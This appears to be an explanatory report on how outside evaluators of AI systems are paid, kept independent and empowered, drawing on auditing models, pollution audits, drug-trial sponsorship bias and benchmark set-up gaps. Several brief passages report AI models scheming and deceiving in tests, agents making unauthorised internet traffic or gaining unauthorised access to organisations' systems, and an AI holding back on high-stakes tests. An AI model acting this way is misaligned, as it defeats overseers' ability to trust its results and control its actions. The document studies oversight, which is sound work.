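AI companies see which kind of auditor they face and then decide whether to do safety work. A company that skips this work develops its system faster and is more likely to win the market, but it risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If an auditor catches it, it must slow down to half the speed of a safe company. Some companies are always safe, some are never safe, and some are safe only when they face a high-quality auditor.

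Bova compares two ways to pay the auditors. Under a bounty, the government pays 1.2 units for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. Under the alternative, which he calls "Vigilant Incentives", the government pays every auditor 1.2 units for each company the auditor oversees, and takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company. The table gives an auditor's average profit per company.

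| How the companies behave | Bounty, high-quality auditor | Bounty, low-quality auditor | Vigilant payment, high-quality auditor | Vigilant payment, low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A larger bounty would make good testing profitable against companies that are never safe, but not against companies that adapt (the bottom row). Companies that adapt behave well whenever a good auditor is watching, so the auditor catches no one and loses 1 unit however large the bounty is. Auditors learn that investing in good testing is unprofitable and stop doing it, and the companies go back to skipping safety work.

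The vigilant payment rewards the good auditor in the bottom row for preventing violations. The auditor keeps the 1.2 units because there was no unsafe company to miss. A poor auditor in the same position misses the unsafe companies and has to return the money.

In symbols, let *g* be the payment, *k* the additional cost of high quality, and *d* the low-quality auditor's detection rate. When companies adapt, quality pays if

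*g* > *k* / (1 − *d*²)

The rate is squared because companies in the model compete in pairs and the auditor keeps the payment only if it catches both. In the example, *k* is 1 and *d* is 0, so any payment above 1 is enough.

Similarly, the Gujarat bonus paid auditors for accurate readings whether or not the plant was breaking the law. The model also supports the earlier warning about paying evaluators according to how many flaws they report. Bova adds that evaluators who win trust and future contracts mainly by catching companies misbehaving are effectively working for a bounty, and may exaggerate minor flaws when companies behave well.

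Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report security flaws in their products, do not have the same problem. Companies offer the money because they want to fix the flaws, and they usually are not punished for them. Bova thinks the problem would appear if a regulator began to punish companies for what bounty hunters found.

### When the better payment fails

The vigilant payment reduces unsafe behaviour but does not end it. As the top row of the table shows, once every company is safe, a poor auditor makes a profit of 1.2 and a good one only 0.2, so some auditors become complacent. Companies then start taking risks again until investing in good testing becomes profitable once more.

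The payment also works only if the government discovers the auditors' mistakes. Suppose it discovers one missed violation in four. A poor auditor facing adaptable companies keeps three-quarters of its payments on average, and good testing is profitable only if the payment is above 4, rather than above 1. The government has to offer this larger sum to every auditor. For AI, the government might easily miss most of the mistakes, since many harms are hard to trace to a particular model. Bova accepts that the government would need to monitor AI companies itself.

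Private auditors may not want such a contract, because even a good auditor will sometimes miss a violation and have to return its fee. The payment had a weaker effect when the model included 10 AI companies instead of 50, which is a bad sign for an industry with only a few leading developers. Reducing the number of auditors from 50 to 10 made no difference.

Bova also worries about "overregulation", by which he means slowing companies down when society would rather let them take the risk. If skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast, companies in the model choose to be safe without auditors only when the chance of disaster is above about 78%. As a group, they would be better off if they were all safe whenever the chance is above about 33%. Auditing therefore helps when the chance is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range, forcing companies to be safe is overregulation in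 the model.

In the basic model, safety work can be excessive even when there is a 30% chance of disaster, because a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. Bova also tries a version in which disasters harm outsiders. If this harm is, for example, 20% as large as society's benefit from getting the technology quickly, auditing does much more good and overregulation is no longer an important concern. The second version is clearly more realistic for the dangers that AI evaluators usually test for, such as help with biological weapons.

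If the payment is above about 2.8 units, auditors in the example would invest in good testing even for companies that they cannot deter. This catches more unsafe companies, but it also slows down some companies that are better left alone in the basic model.

### Evaluators that take no fees

An evaluator that takes no money from developers, such as METR, has no contract to lose, but it still needs their permission to test unreleased models. Developers can therefore still choose who tests these models, whereas the Gujarat plants could not choose a more lenient auditor or refuse the one they were given.

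When the developer doesn't pay for an evaluation, a philanthropist often does. A donor has less reason than a developer to want a favourable result, though a donor who owned shares in an AI company would have a similar conflict of interest.

The main objection to philanthropic funding is that donors decide which dangers get attention. If most donors care about catastrophes, an evaluator that wants to study mistakes in software that screens job applicants will find it harder to raise money. Kalkar and colleagues complain that plans for independent evaluation already concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and neglect everyday uses. Two of them run a testing initiative for AI in real-world use, so they have an interest in making this objection, but it is still reasonable. Donors can also lose interest before an evaluator has had the several years it may need to train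 specialists and build good tests.

### Firms that developers hire

Commissioned firms may be the quickest way to get more evaluators, because they can grow as fast as developers are willing to pay them. The main objection is that they may be lenient to win repeat work. Kalkar and colleagues compare this risk to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating.

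Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that isolates the effect of payment more directly. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Reputation can give auditors a reason to report accurately. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They expect reputation to matter more in markets with few auditors, where each has a well-known name to protect. But they note that a few firms dominated American financial auditing and credit rating, and these industries still produced unreliable reports.

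A commissioned firm has a larger conflict of interest if it also sells the developer other services. American law limits the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI evaluators, who would sell no advice or repairs to a company they evaluate. A strict version of this rule would also have ruled out an evaluator like Accenture, which was already promoting Anthropic's products.

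Dave and colleagues used their simulated AI market to explore a different kind of payment, in which developers buy extra attempts at a benchmark or early access to it. Rich developers could then submit many versions and publish only the best score. Investors might mistake the inflated score for quality and give those developers more money, which could concentrate the market among fewer developers.

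The simulation gives no reason to expect paid submissions either to concentrate the real market or to spread it out. Market concentration moved in one direction when the simulated developers followed fixed rules and in the other when language models made their decisions. Dave and colleagues used few runs for this comparison, so part of the disagreement may be chance.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to insure themselves against the harm their systems cause. The insurer would then have a reason to pay for good tests, because it would lose money if it underestimated the risk and might lose the customer to a cheaper rival if it overestimated it. A firm hired by the developer, by contrast, can gain from a flattering report even if the report turns out to be wrong.

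The main objection is that an insurer, like a developer with capped liability, cares only about harm it has to pay for. If a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm but the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer expects to lose only $10 million and would not spend more than that on finding the flaw. It would spend nothing to prevent harms that victims cannot trace to the developer.

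Insurers also have little experience of large AI accidents on which to base their prices. And an insurer that paid for a test might keep the results to itself, since they would help its competitors. The price of insurance would give the developer a reason to be more careful, but the public might learn very little.

### Public bodies

A public evaluator doesn't depend on developers for business, and a government can give it legal rights to information. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looked at auditing in nine other industries and recommended that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require deep access to AI models, because these tests involve very sensitive information and are expensive to verify. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues thought private auditors under public oversight could do black-box tests and reviews of a company's governance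 and security more efficiently.

In Bova's model, if a government regulator tests every company itself and catches as many unsafe ones as a good private auditor, it deters more of them because it never becomes complacent. But it also keeps testing and punishing companies when the basic model implies they should be left alone, whereas private auditors stop investing in those cases. Bova therefore prefers private auditors when the government is unsure how large the risks are. This argument is much weaker if AI accidents harm outsiders, because overregulation then matters less. The comparison also assumes that a public body always does high-quality work, which depends on its budget and staff.

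The Gujarat project included a separate experiment with public inspectors. According to a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the regulator's inspections rose from about two to four a year at a randomly chosen half of the plants. The inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the inspections had little effect because a plant still had several steps to go before it faced a penalty.

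This suggests that a government gains little by paying for more AI tests if developers face few consequences for failing them. It does not show that private auditors work better than public inspectors, since the estimates for both are too imprecise for a fair comparison.

The main objection to public evaluation is that a government may want its country's AI companies to succeed, and so cut its evaluator's budget or press it to be lenient, as critics of the American testing centre fear. Kalkar and colleagues also mention government salary caps, which make it hard to compete with AI companies for skilled staff. They want a separate public or nonprofit body to decide who is qualified to evaluate AI. That body would not do evaluations itself, so it would never have to judge its own work.

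### A pooled fund

A pooled fund is the closest of these schemes to the Gujarat experiment. Kalkar and colleagues propose one to pay "independent verification organizations", licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets specific requirements. The law would require AI companies to pay fees into the fund in advance, on a sliding scale. An administrator governed by neither the companies nor the evaluators would choose and pay the evaluators.

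Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan of the tests they intend to run. A committee would check their expertise, security and conflicts of interest before comparing prices. If several were qualified, it could rotate the work among them. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement.

The fund would pay evaluators when they reached agreed milestones, such as delivering their evidence. They would get no extra money for a favourable result or for finding many failures, which avoids the problem with bounties. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. These repeat tests would serve the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat.

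Most of the existing arrangements that Kalkar and colleagues take as models lack at least one important part of this plan:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Difference from the proposed fund |
|---|---|---|
| US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Public companies and brokers, through compulsory fees | It oversees auditors, but companies still hire their own |
| "Skilled person" reviews for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority | The financial firm under review | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer |
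| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about deleted posts | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | It depends on one company to add more money |
| International Accord on safety in clothing factories | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | Brands join voluntarily |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | It funds research instead of checking one company's product |

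In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired the auditor directly. A pooled fund to pay AI evaluators would therefore be fairly new, and the best evidence for it still comes from an experiment on pollution audits.

The proposal is weakest on how it rewards good testing. The fund would accept an evaluator's work if certified staff did it, followed the plan and explained any changes. An evaluator that carefully followed a mediocre plan and missed a dangerous flaw would still get paid. In Bova's model, an evaluator paid the same whatever it misses has no reason to invest in better tests. Kalkar and colleagues do propose regular quality reviews, after which a poor evaluator could face penalties, get fewer assignments or lose its licence. For these reviews to have the same effect as the vigilant payment, reviewers would have to look for flaws the evaluator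 missed as well as check its paperwork.

The main objection to a fund is that it gives someone else the power to choose evaluators, and developers then have a reason to lobby whoever holds it. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this with fixed terms for committee members, yearly public audits of the fund, and a public body that approves its fees. The administrator would also need to know a lot about AI testing to judge the bids, and people with that knowledge often come from the companies or the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that neither the administrator nor the bodies that would certify evaluators exist yet.

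Cost is a smaller obstacle than making developers pay for an evaluator they did not choose. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, which a leading developer could easily afford. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate independent verification organisations but does not require developers to use them. If the fund were also voluntary, a developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could stop paying and hire another.

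## What follows when an evaluator finds a problem

A developer can pay into a pooled fund, accept the evaluator assigned to it, read an accurate report of a dangerous flaw, and still release the system. An evaluator without authority makes developers more careful only if someone else responds to its findings.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to see what a company did, and an independent body must be able to make the company justify it and to impose consequences. Rost finds that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meets all three conditions for medical devices that use AI. It reviews the evidence before a device is sold, its advisory committees discuss that evidence, and it can order recalls or withdraw a device's authorisation. An evaluator that only observes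 and reports meets the first condition and must rely on others for the other two.

A finding can easily get lost if it has to pass through several people. Suppose an evaluator tells an engineer, who must tell a manager, who must tell the chief executive, who must then decide to act. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance of happening, the company acts only 41% of the time. If the finding instead goes separately to the board, a large customer and a regulator, and each has a 40% chance of reacting, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them will. But if all three rely on the same summary, and the developer has removed the finding from it, none of them will react.

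### Inside the company

People who see a warning sign may not understand it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026, but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, the month of the Hugging Face attack. An outside evaluator's report could also go unread or be misunderstood.

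The developer may also dispute the finding, sometimes with good reason. The evaluator may have tested an old version or used a scenario that would never occur in practice. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the developer either correct the problem or explain in writing why it disagrees. The evaluator would then retest the system and check whether the repair had broken anything else. A panel of other evaluators would consider technical disputes, and any unresolved problem would stay on the record.

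A company that accepts the finding may still decide that delaying the release would cost too much. The news site The Information estimated that Anthropic had agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing in the eleven months to August 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues think commitments like these push companies to move quickly. A company has to keep paying for its computers while a finished model is held back for repairs and earns nothing.

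The board can overrule the executives, but it often knows only what they tell it, so the AI Evaluator Forum asked in its letter for evaluators to be able to speak to the board directly. Even then, the directors may not understand the finding, or may put the same commercial deadline ahead of it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to write a record before each important decision, setting out the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. The public summary would name anyone who overrode a serious warning but not the people who objected, so that junior staff could object safely. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the record achieves little unless it can lead to consequences. It could also make managers choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients.

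### When business customers make safety pay

Customers can make a flaw expensive for the developer even if the board does nothing. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models one company that provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. A safer model saves the agencies money, so the provider can charge more for it.

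The provider keeps only part of this gain, because it pays for its safety work first and then negotiates a fee with each business separately. Suppose a repair costs $6 million and would save each of ten agencies $1 million. The industry as a whole would gain $4 million from the repair. But if the provider and each agency split the saving equally, the provider can raise its fees by only $5 million in total, so it doesn't fix the flaw. The agencies would gain by paying for the repair together, but in the model each one negotiates alone.

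In symbols, let φ be the provider's share of the gain. Let ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measure how well the provider's safety training carries over to the businesses' own tasks. If the provider charges a flat subscription and the businesses also do some safety training themselves, the amount of safety training the provider does, as a fraction of the amount that would maximise the industry's profit, is

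φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

If φ and ρ are both a half, the provider does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry.

The final products may be just as safe, because in these conditions the businesses make up the difference with their own training. The industry then wastes money, since each business pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them. A small business that can't retrain a model can't fix the problem this way.

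Competition between the businesses encourages safety, since a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. In an extension of the model, competition between providers lowers fees for businesses that can switch, but their provider spends the same amount on safety.

The model also assumes that the businesses know how safe the AI system is. In practice they often don't, and they will not pay more to fix a flaw they have never heard of. An outside evaluator can bring the market closer to the model if its findings reach the businesses. Kalkar and colleagues want each business to receive the findings that concern its own use of a system, without the developer's trade secrets.

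Customers may struggle to get even basic information about a system from its developer. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data from its automated system. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the agency could not give the state's auditors credible, complete and timely data, which hampered later audits.

### When the harm falls on other people

Business customers have much less reason to react to a flaw that does not hurt them. If criminals use the travel agencies' AI model to defraud strangers, the agencies lose nothing. However well an evaluator describes the problem, they will not pay more for a model without it unless they fear the embarrassment of using this one.

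The market model leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare does not count direct harm to consumers. We can therefore learn little from it about many of the dangers that frontier evaluators test for, such as help with biological weapons.

Many American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly classed as high-risk. A wrong score can lead to a longer sentence, which harms the defendant rather than the court using the program. Even so, Rost reports that several jurisdictions restricted or withdrew such tools after criticism. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS, but required written warnings about its limitations and barred judges from letting it determine a sentence. Public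 bodies answer to voters and higher courts, so they may react to an outside finding that a private customer would ignore.

A law can give businesses a reason to prevent harm to others by making them pay for it, but it may not matter much which company pays. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, moving existing liability from businesses to their AI provider does not make anyone safer, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. Adding liability for harm that nobody previously paid for increases safety work if that work can prevent most of the harm. Otherwise, the added liability mainly reduces profits, and companies may spend less on safety.

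### Insurers, investors and the public

An insurer that sees a bad report can raise the premium, demand a repair or refuse cover. It can't do any of this if the developer withholds the report, and has little reason to if the policy doesn't cover the harm.

Investors could also press a developer to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask pension funds and other large shareholders to find out who at each AI company can stop a release, and to vote accordingly. They argue that these funds would lose money if a flaw spread through the economy, because the funds also own shares in thousands of businesses that use AI. But they say investors have so far priced in speed and not risk. A shareholder who expects a rival to gain from a delay may still want the company to release the system despite the evaluator's findings.

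The public usually gets the least information. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the company and the body that oversees evaluators would receive the full report, and so would a regulator or court if the system needed correcting. Everyone else would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. This would protect secrets and keep dangerous details from criminals, but it may leave journalists and voters with too little information to judge whether the company's response was good enough.

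### Whether findings have changed releases

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it publicly or internally because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May and published Apollo's advice in the system card. Anthropic said it had since reduced the main cause, which was that early versions followed harmful instructions too readily.

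Anthropic did not release the version Apollo objected to, but Apollo's advice may not have been the reason. Anthropic said that its own staff had seen similar behaviour, so it might have made the repair anyway, and developers don't normally release early versions. Anthropic didn't simply ignore Apollo either, because it went on to change the version that the advice concerned.

The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 are not a clear example either, because CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on them, according to Transformer. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, and officials may have wanted to do that whatever the tests found. Officials may also have relied on results they did not publish.

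METR and Redwood Research had a more direct effect at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw they found in the safeguards it was using. The fixes changed how OpenAI monitored its agents, but no one has said that they changed when it released a model. They probably cost less than a long delay would have, and OpenAI had its own reasons to want better monitoring after the Hugging Face attack.

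Bad news about one developer can also lead another to look for problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic may have expected journalists and governments to ask about this anyway, but its staff had not reported the cases before the search.

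These cases are too few to show how often findings matter. They may also give a biased picture, because a company that quietly cancels a release after a bad report has no reason to announce it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how many decisions a company changed after somebody challenged them. That would be more useful than counting stopped releases, since a good challenge may lead to a repair long before a release has to be stopped. The company would have to record its original plan before seeing the evaluator's report, or it could later falsely claim to have changed its mind.

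### What the rules require

Few of the rules in force or under discussion in late 2026 require anyone to act on an outside evaluator's findings, and some do not require an outside evaluation at all.

| Rule | Status | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Law | Voluntary |
| California's AB 1405 | Law | Covers the auditors, who must register by 2029 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law | Yearly from 2028 for large frontier developers |
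| New York's RAISE Act | Law, taking effect in January 2027 | Not required |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Law, with a voluntary code | Expected of companies that sign the code, with exceptions |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in the US Congress | Every six months for the largest developers |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Promised, but not legally enforceable |

A California law, SB 813, lets the state designate independent verification organisations. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires these organisations to report to the state every year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but not on what they found. The state could therefore learn a lot about how an evaluator works without hearing that a particular system is dangerous.

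The law leaves most of the consequences to the courts. An early draft would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or damage if an approved body had certified their system. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. In the final version, a court may treat the fact that an audit took place as relevant but not conclusive.

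The earlier drafts would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law gives them less reason to do either. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the state Senate passed one version 31 to 7 in January and accepted the final one in August with no votes against.

Illinois goes further than California by requiring audits. The auditors, who must be competent and financially independent of the developers, will assess catastrophic risks. New York instead requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An outside evaluator's bad test result is not necessarily an incident, so a developer might not have to report it.

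The European Union comes closest to connecting an evaluator's finding with a decision about the model. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets them do this themselves. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. These companies send the available outside reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can carry out its own evaluation and can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a bad outside report does not automatically trigger any of these steps.

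Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department would check whether developers were reducing catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues compared eight American laws and bills, including this one, and none of the main provisions they list blocks a release after a failed evaluation.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the government should act only if an evaluation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A finding that a model wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants would fall far short of this threshold.

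The Great American AI Act would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without this protection, a small nonprofit might tone down its report for fear that a rich developer would sue. But the protection would also make it harder to hold a careless evaluator responsible.

The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to AP. An audit that finds problems could therefore reach the directors, but the accord gives no one the legal power to make them respond. Kalkar and colleagues worry that letting companies police themselves could devalue independent verification.

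### Giving evaluators the power to stop a release

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to turn evaluators into supervisors. An independent team inside each leading AI company could stop three kinds of action:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside an isolated test environment

The team would escalate a concern through the company, much as Charnock and colleagues propose for embedded evaluators, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop the company would not report to its chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. Three of the four researchers behind the proposal work on tools for reviewing decisions and disclose that this gives them an interest in companies adopting such procedures.

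A supervisor with this power would probably get more attention for its milder warnings, because a company has less reason to take a concern seriously if it knows the supervisor can't act on it. The power is most valuable when nobody can undo the decision. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights for download can't take back the copies, so a critical report a month later comes too late.

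Evaluators make mistakes. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous systems and also 10% of safe ones. If one system in ten is dangerous, half of the flagged systems are dangerous. If only one in 100 is, the test flags 11 safe systems for every dangerous one. Stopping every flagged system is then worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous one does more than 11 times as much harm as needlessly stopping a safe one. This is plausible for a system that could help cause a pandemic, but much less so for one that sometimes gives bad travel advice.

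A short stop needs less evidence than a long one because it does less harm if the evaluator is wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest an emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, with a quick right of appeal. The evaluator could use the time to repeat the test. But even a few days might matter to a company racing a rival, and a developer that expected frequent stops might show its evaluators less.

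The power to stop a release could also make the evidence worse. In Tian's model, an AI system holds back more on a test when more depends on the score, and a company's staff might likewise be less candid with someone who could halt their project. An evaluator with this power would also have more reason than one that only reports to play down a flaw it found after approving a release, because the flaw would show that the approval was a mistake.

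Responsibility may also become less clear. If a supervisor could have stopped a harmful release and didn't, the developer can say that the supervisor allowed it. If the decision stays with the company, it's clear who approved the release. Kalkar and colleagues also want lawmakers rather than evaluators to decide which risks call for government action, partly because evaluators could otherwise impose their own priorities on everyone else. Voters can't remove the head of a nonprofit the way they can remove a government that makes bad choices.

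Supervisors with legal powers don't always use them. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but it had not used the strongest one by the time the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record and explain their decisions not to act, as well as those to stop something. They also want supervisors to serve fixed terms and to wait before working for the company they oversaw.

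The FDA shows that one agency can both judge evidence and decide whether a product goes on sale. But most of the AI devices it has authorised do one narrow task, and its reviewers can assess how well they work. Nobody can yet assess a frontier model as reliably, so an evaluator with the same power would have to make many more decisions on weak evidence.

An intermediate arrangement seems more sensible for now. A serious finding could automatically pause a release for a few days while a separate public body decided whether to extend the pause. The evaluator would have to explain its evidence to that body, and the company could not ignore the report. People would still argue about what counted as serious. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that even with fixed rules, people still have to use judgement when they write a rule and when they check whether a case meets it.

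Developers could agree to such pauses by contract before any law required them. New York's banks did something similar in the nineteenth century, when their clearing house examined its members and could suspend or expel them. But an AI company that faced the loss of years of work could leave the agreement or move the project to another country. The first company to sign would also risk falling behind the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that the power to stop releases take effect only once a set number of developers have signed. Until then, they ask each company to publish who can stop a release and who can override that person, which it can do without waiting for its rivals.

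## What happens when both sides test the same thing

Giving outside evaluators more power achieves little if they only report what the developer would have reported anyway. One way to check whether their findings would differ is to compare tests of the same product by people with different interests. Some of the best comparisons come from medicine, because drug companies often pay for tests of their own drugs and other people test the same drugs.

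### The same drugs with different sponsors

In 1993, the drug company Wyeth introduced an antidepressant called Effexor. Over the next 15 years or so, it paid for trials comparing Effexor with Prozac, made by its rival Eli Lilly. Effexor was more effective in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, looked for the same pattern in 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. All the trials were randomized, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which drug.

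Comparing company trials with all other trials would be misleading. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* found that industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that a treatment worked well. But Oostrom found that companies test more effective drugs and compare them with weaker ones, which would produce a gap even if nobody was biased. Oostrom therefore compared only trials of the same pair of drugs and asked whether a drug did better against the other when its maker was involved.

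The antidepressant paroxetine shows how this works. The table gives the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half.

| | Paroxetine | Placebo | Advantage of paroxetine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that paroxetine's maker sponsored | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Other trials | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

Sponsorship therefore added 14 points to paroxetine's apparent advantage. Across all the drugs, it added 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best in its trial.

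The effect was larger, at 0.25 standard deviations, when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials with each other. In those trials, one company may want the first drug to do better and another company the second, so their biases favor different drugs. Comparing two AI companies' tests of each other's models might show a similarly exaggerated gap.

Companies tend to run their trials earlier in a drug's life, when results might be unusually good, but this explains little of the effect. When Oostrom looked only at trials run after a drug's approval, the effect fell by 15%. The evidence is weaker for antipsychotics, where there were too few trials to rule out chance.

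### Missing results

Oostrom found little sign that companies got better results by designing their trials differently. Differences in features such as dose, trial length and the patients' age explained about 4% of the effect, though the estimate is imprecise and the true share could be as high as 45%. The data also left out some features that might matter, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

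Unpublished trials explain much more. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well. The pattern was much weaker for unsponsored drugs. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials and estimated what would happen if the missing trials were similar to these. The estimate depends heavily on how many are missing.

| Assumption | Share of the sponsorship effect explained by publication bias |
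|---|---|
| Only the 77 known unpublished trials are missing | 20% |
| Each known unpublished trial stands for four | About 50% |
| For every trial in the data, published or not, four took place | About 90% |

The last assumption comes from a register of clinical trials, where only 23% of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in Oostrom's data. But nobody knows whether the trials that are still hidden resemble the 77, and the margins of error are wide.

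The published trials may be mostly accurate and still mislead doctors because other trials went unpublished, much as the scores of withdrawn model variants were missing from Chatbot Arena. Checking the published trials more carefully would not solve this problem.

Registration seems to reduce the sponsorship effect. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. The effect was significantly smaller after that, and smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. However, other reporting rules became stricter at about the same time, including through a US law in 2007, so registration may not be the only cause.

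This is some of the best evidence for making AI developers register their tests in advance. AI tests would be harder to register well than psychiatric trials, which use a few standard measures of success, because an AI tester can change the result a great deal by changing the software around the model.

### An early dispute over o3

AI developers and outsiders often get different scores on what looks like the same test. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, tested o3 after OpenAI released it in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%.

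Differences in the tests and in the model could explain the result that many people took as evidence that OpenAI had exaggerated. Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems, and OpenAI may have given the model more computing power or better supporting software. OpenAI also released a different version of o3 from the one it had tested in December.

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, which gave outsiders another reason to be suspicious. The two scores can't show whether bias played any part, because the tests differed in too many ways.

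### One tester and two set-ups

Changing only the set-up can produce an even larger gap. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the same set of games, depending on the software that connected the model to them. ARC Prize ran both tests, so the gap can't be due to who did the testing.

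In the "Standard" set-up, the model decides which notes to keep as it plays. It works the same way for every company's models. The "Provider Adapter" set-up instead uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize tried both with different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
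|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's features, Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting than at the highest setting without them. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

Both results are useful. A customer comparing models from several companies would want the Standard score, while one who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's features would want the other. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should usually pay more attention to the higher score, because a malicious user would choose whichever set-up works best.

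Comparing scores from different set-ups is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored in the Standard set-up. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt saying that Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels. That figure also came from the Provider Adapter set-up. The quotation is genuine, but an outside tester's endorsement can give readers too favourable an impression if they don't know which set-up it describes.

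### One set of runs and three scores

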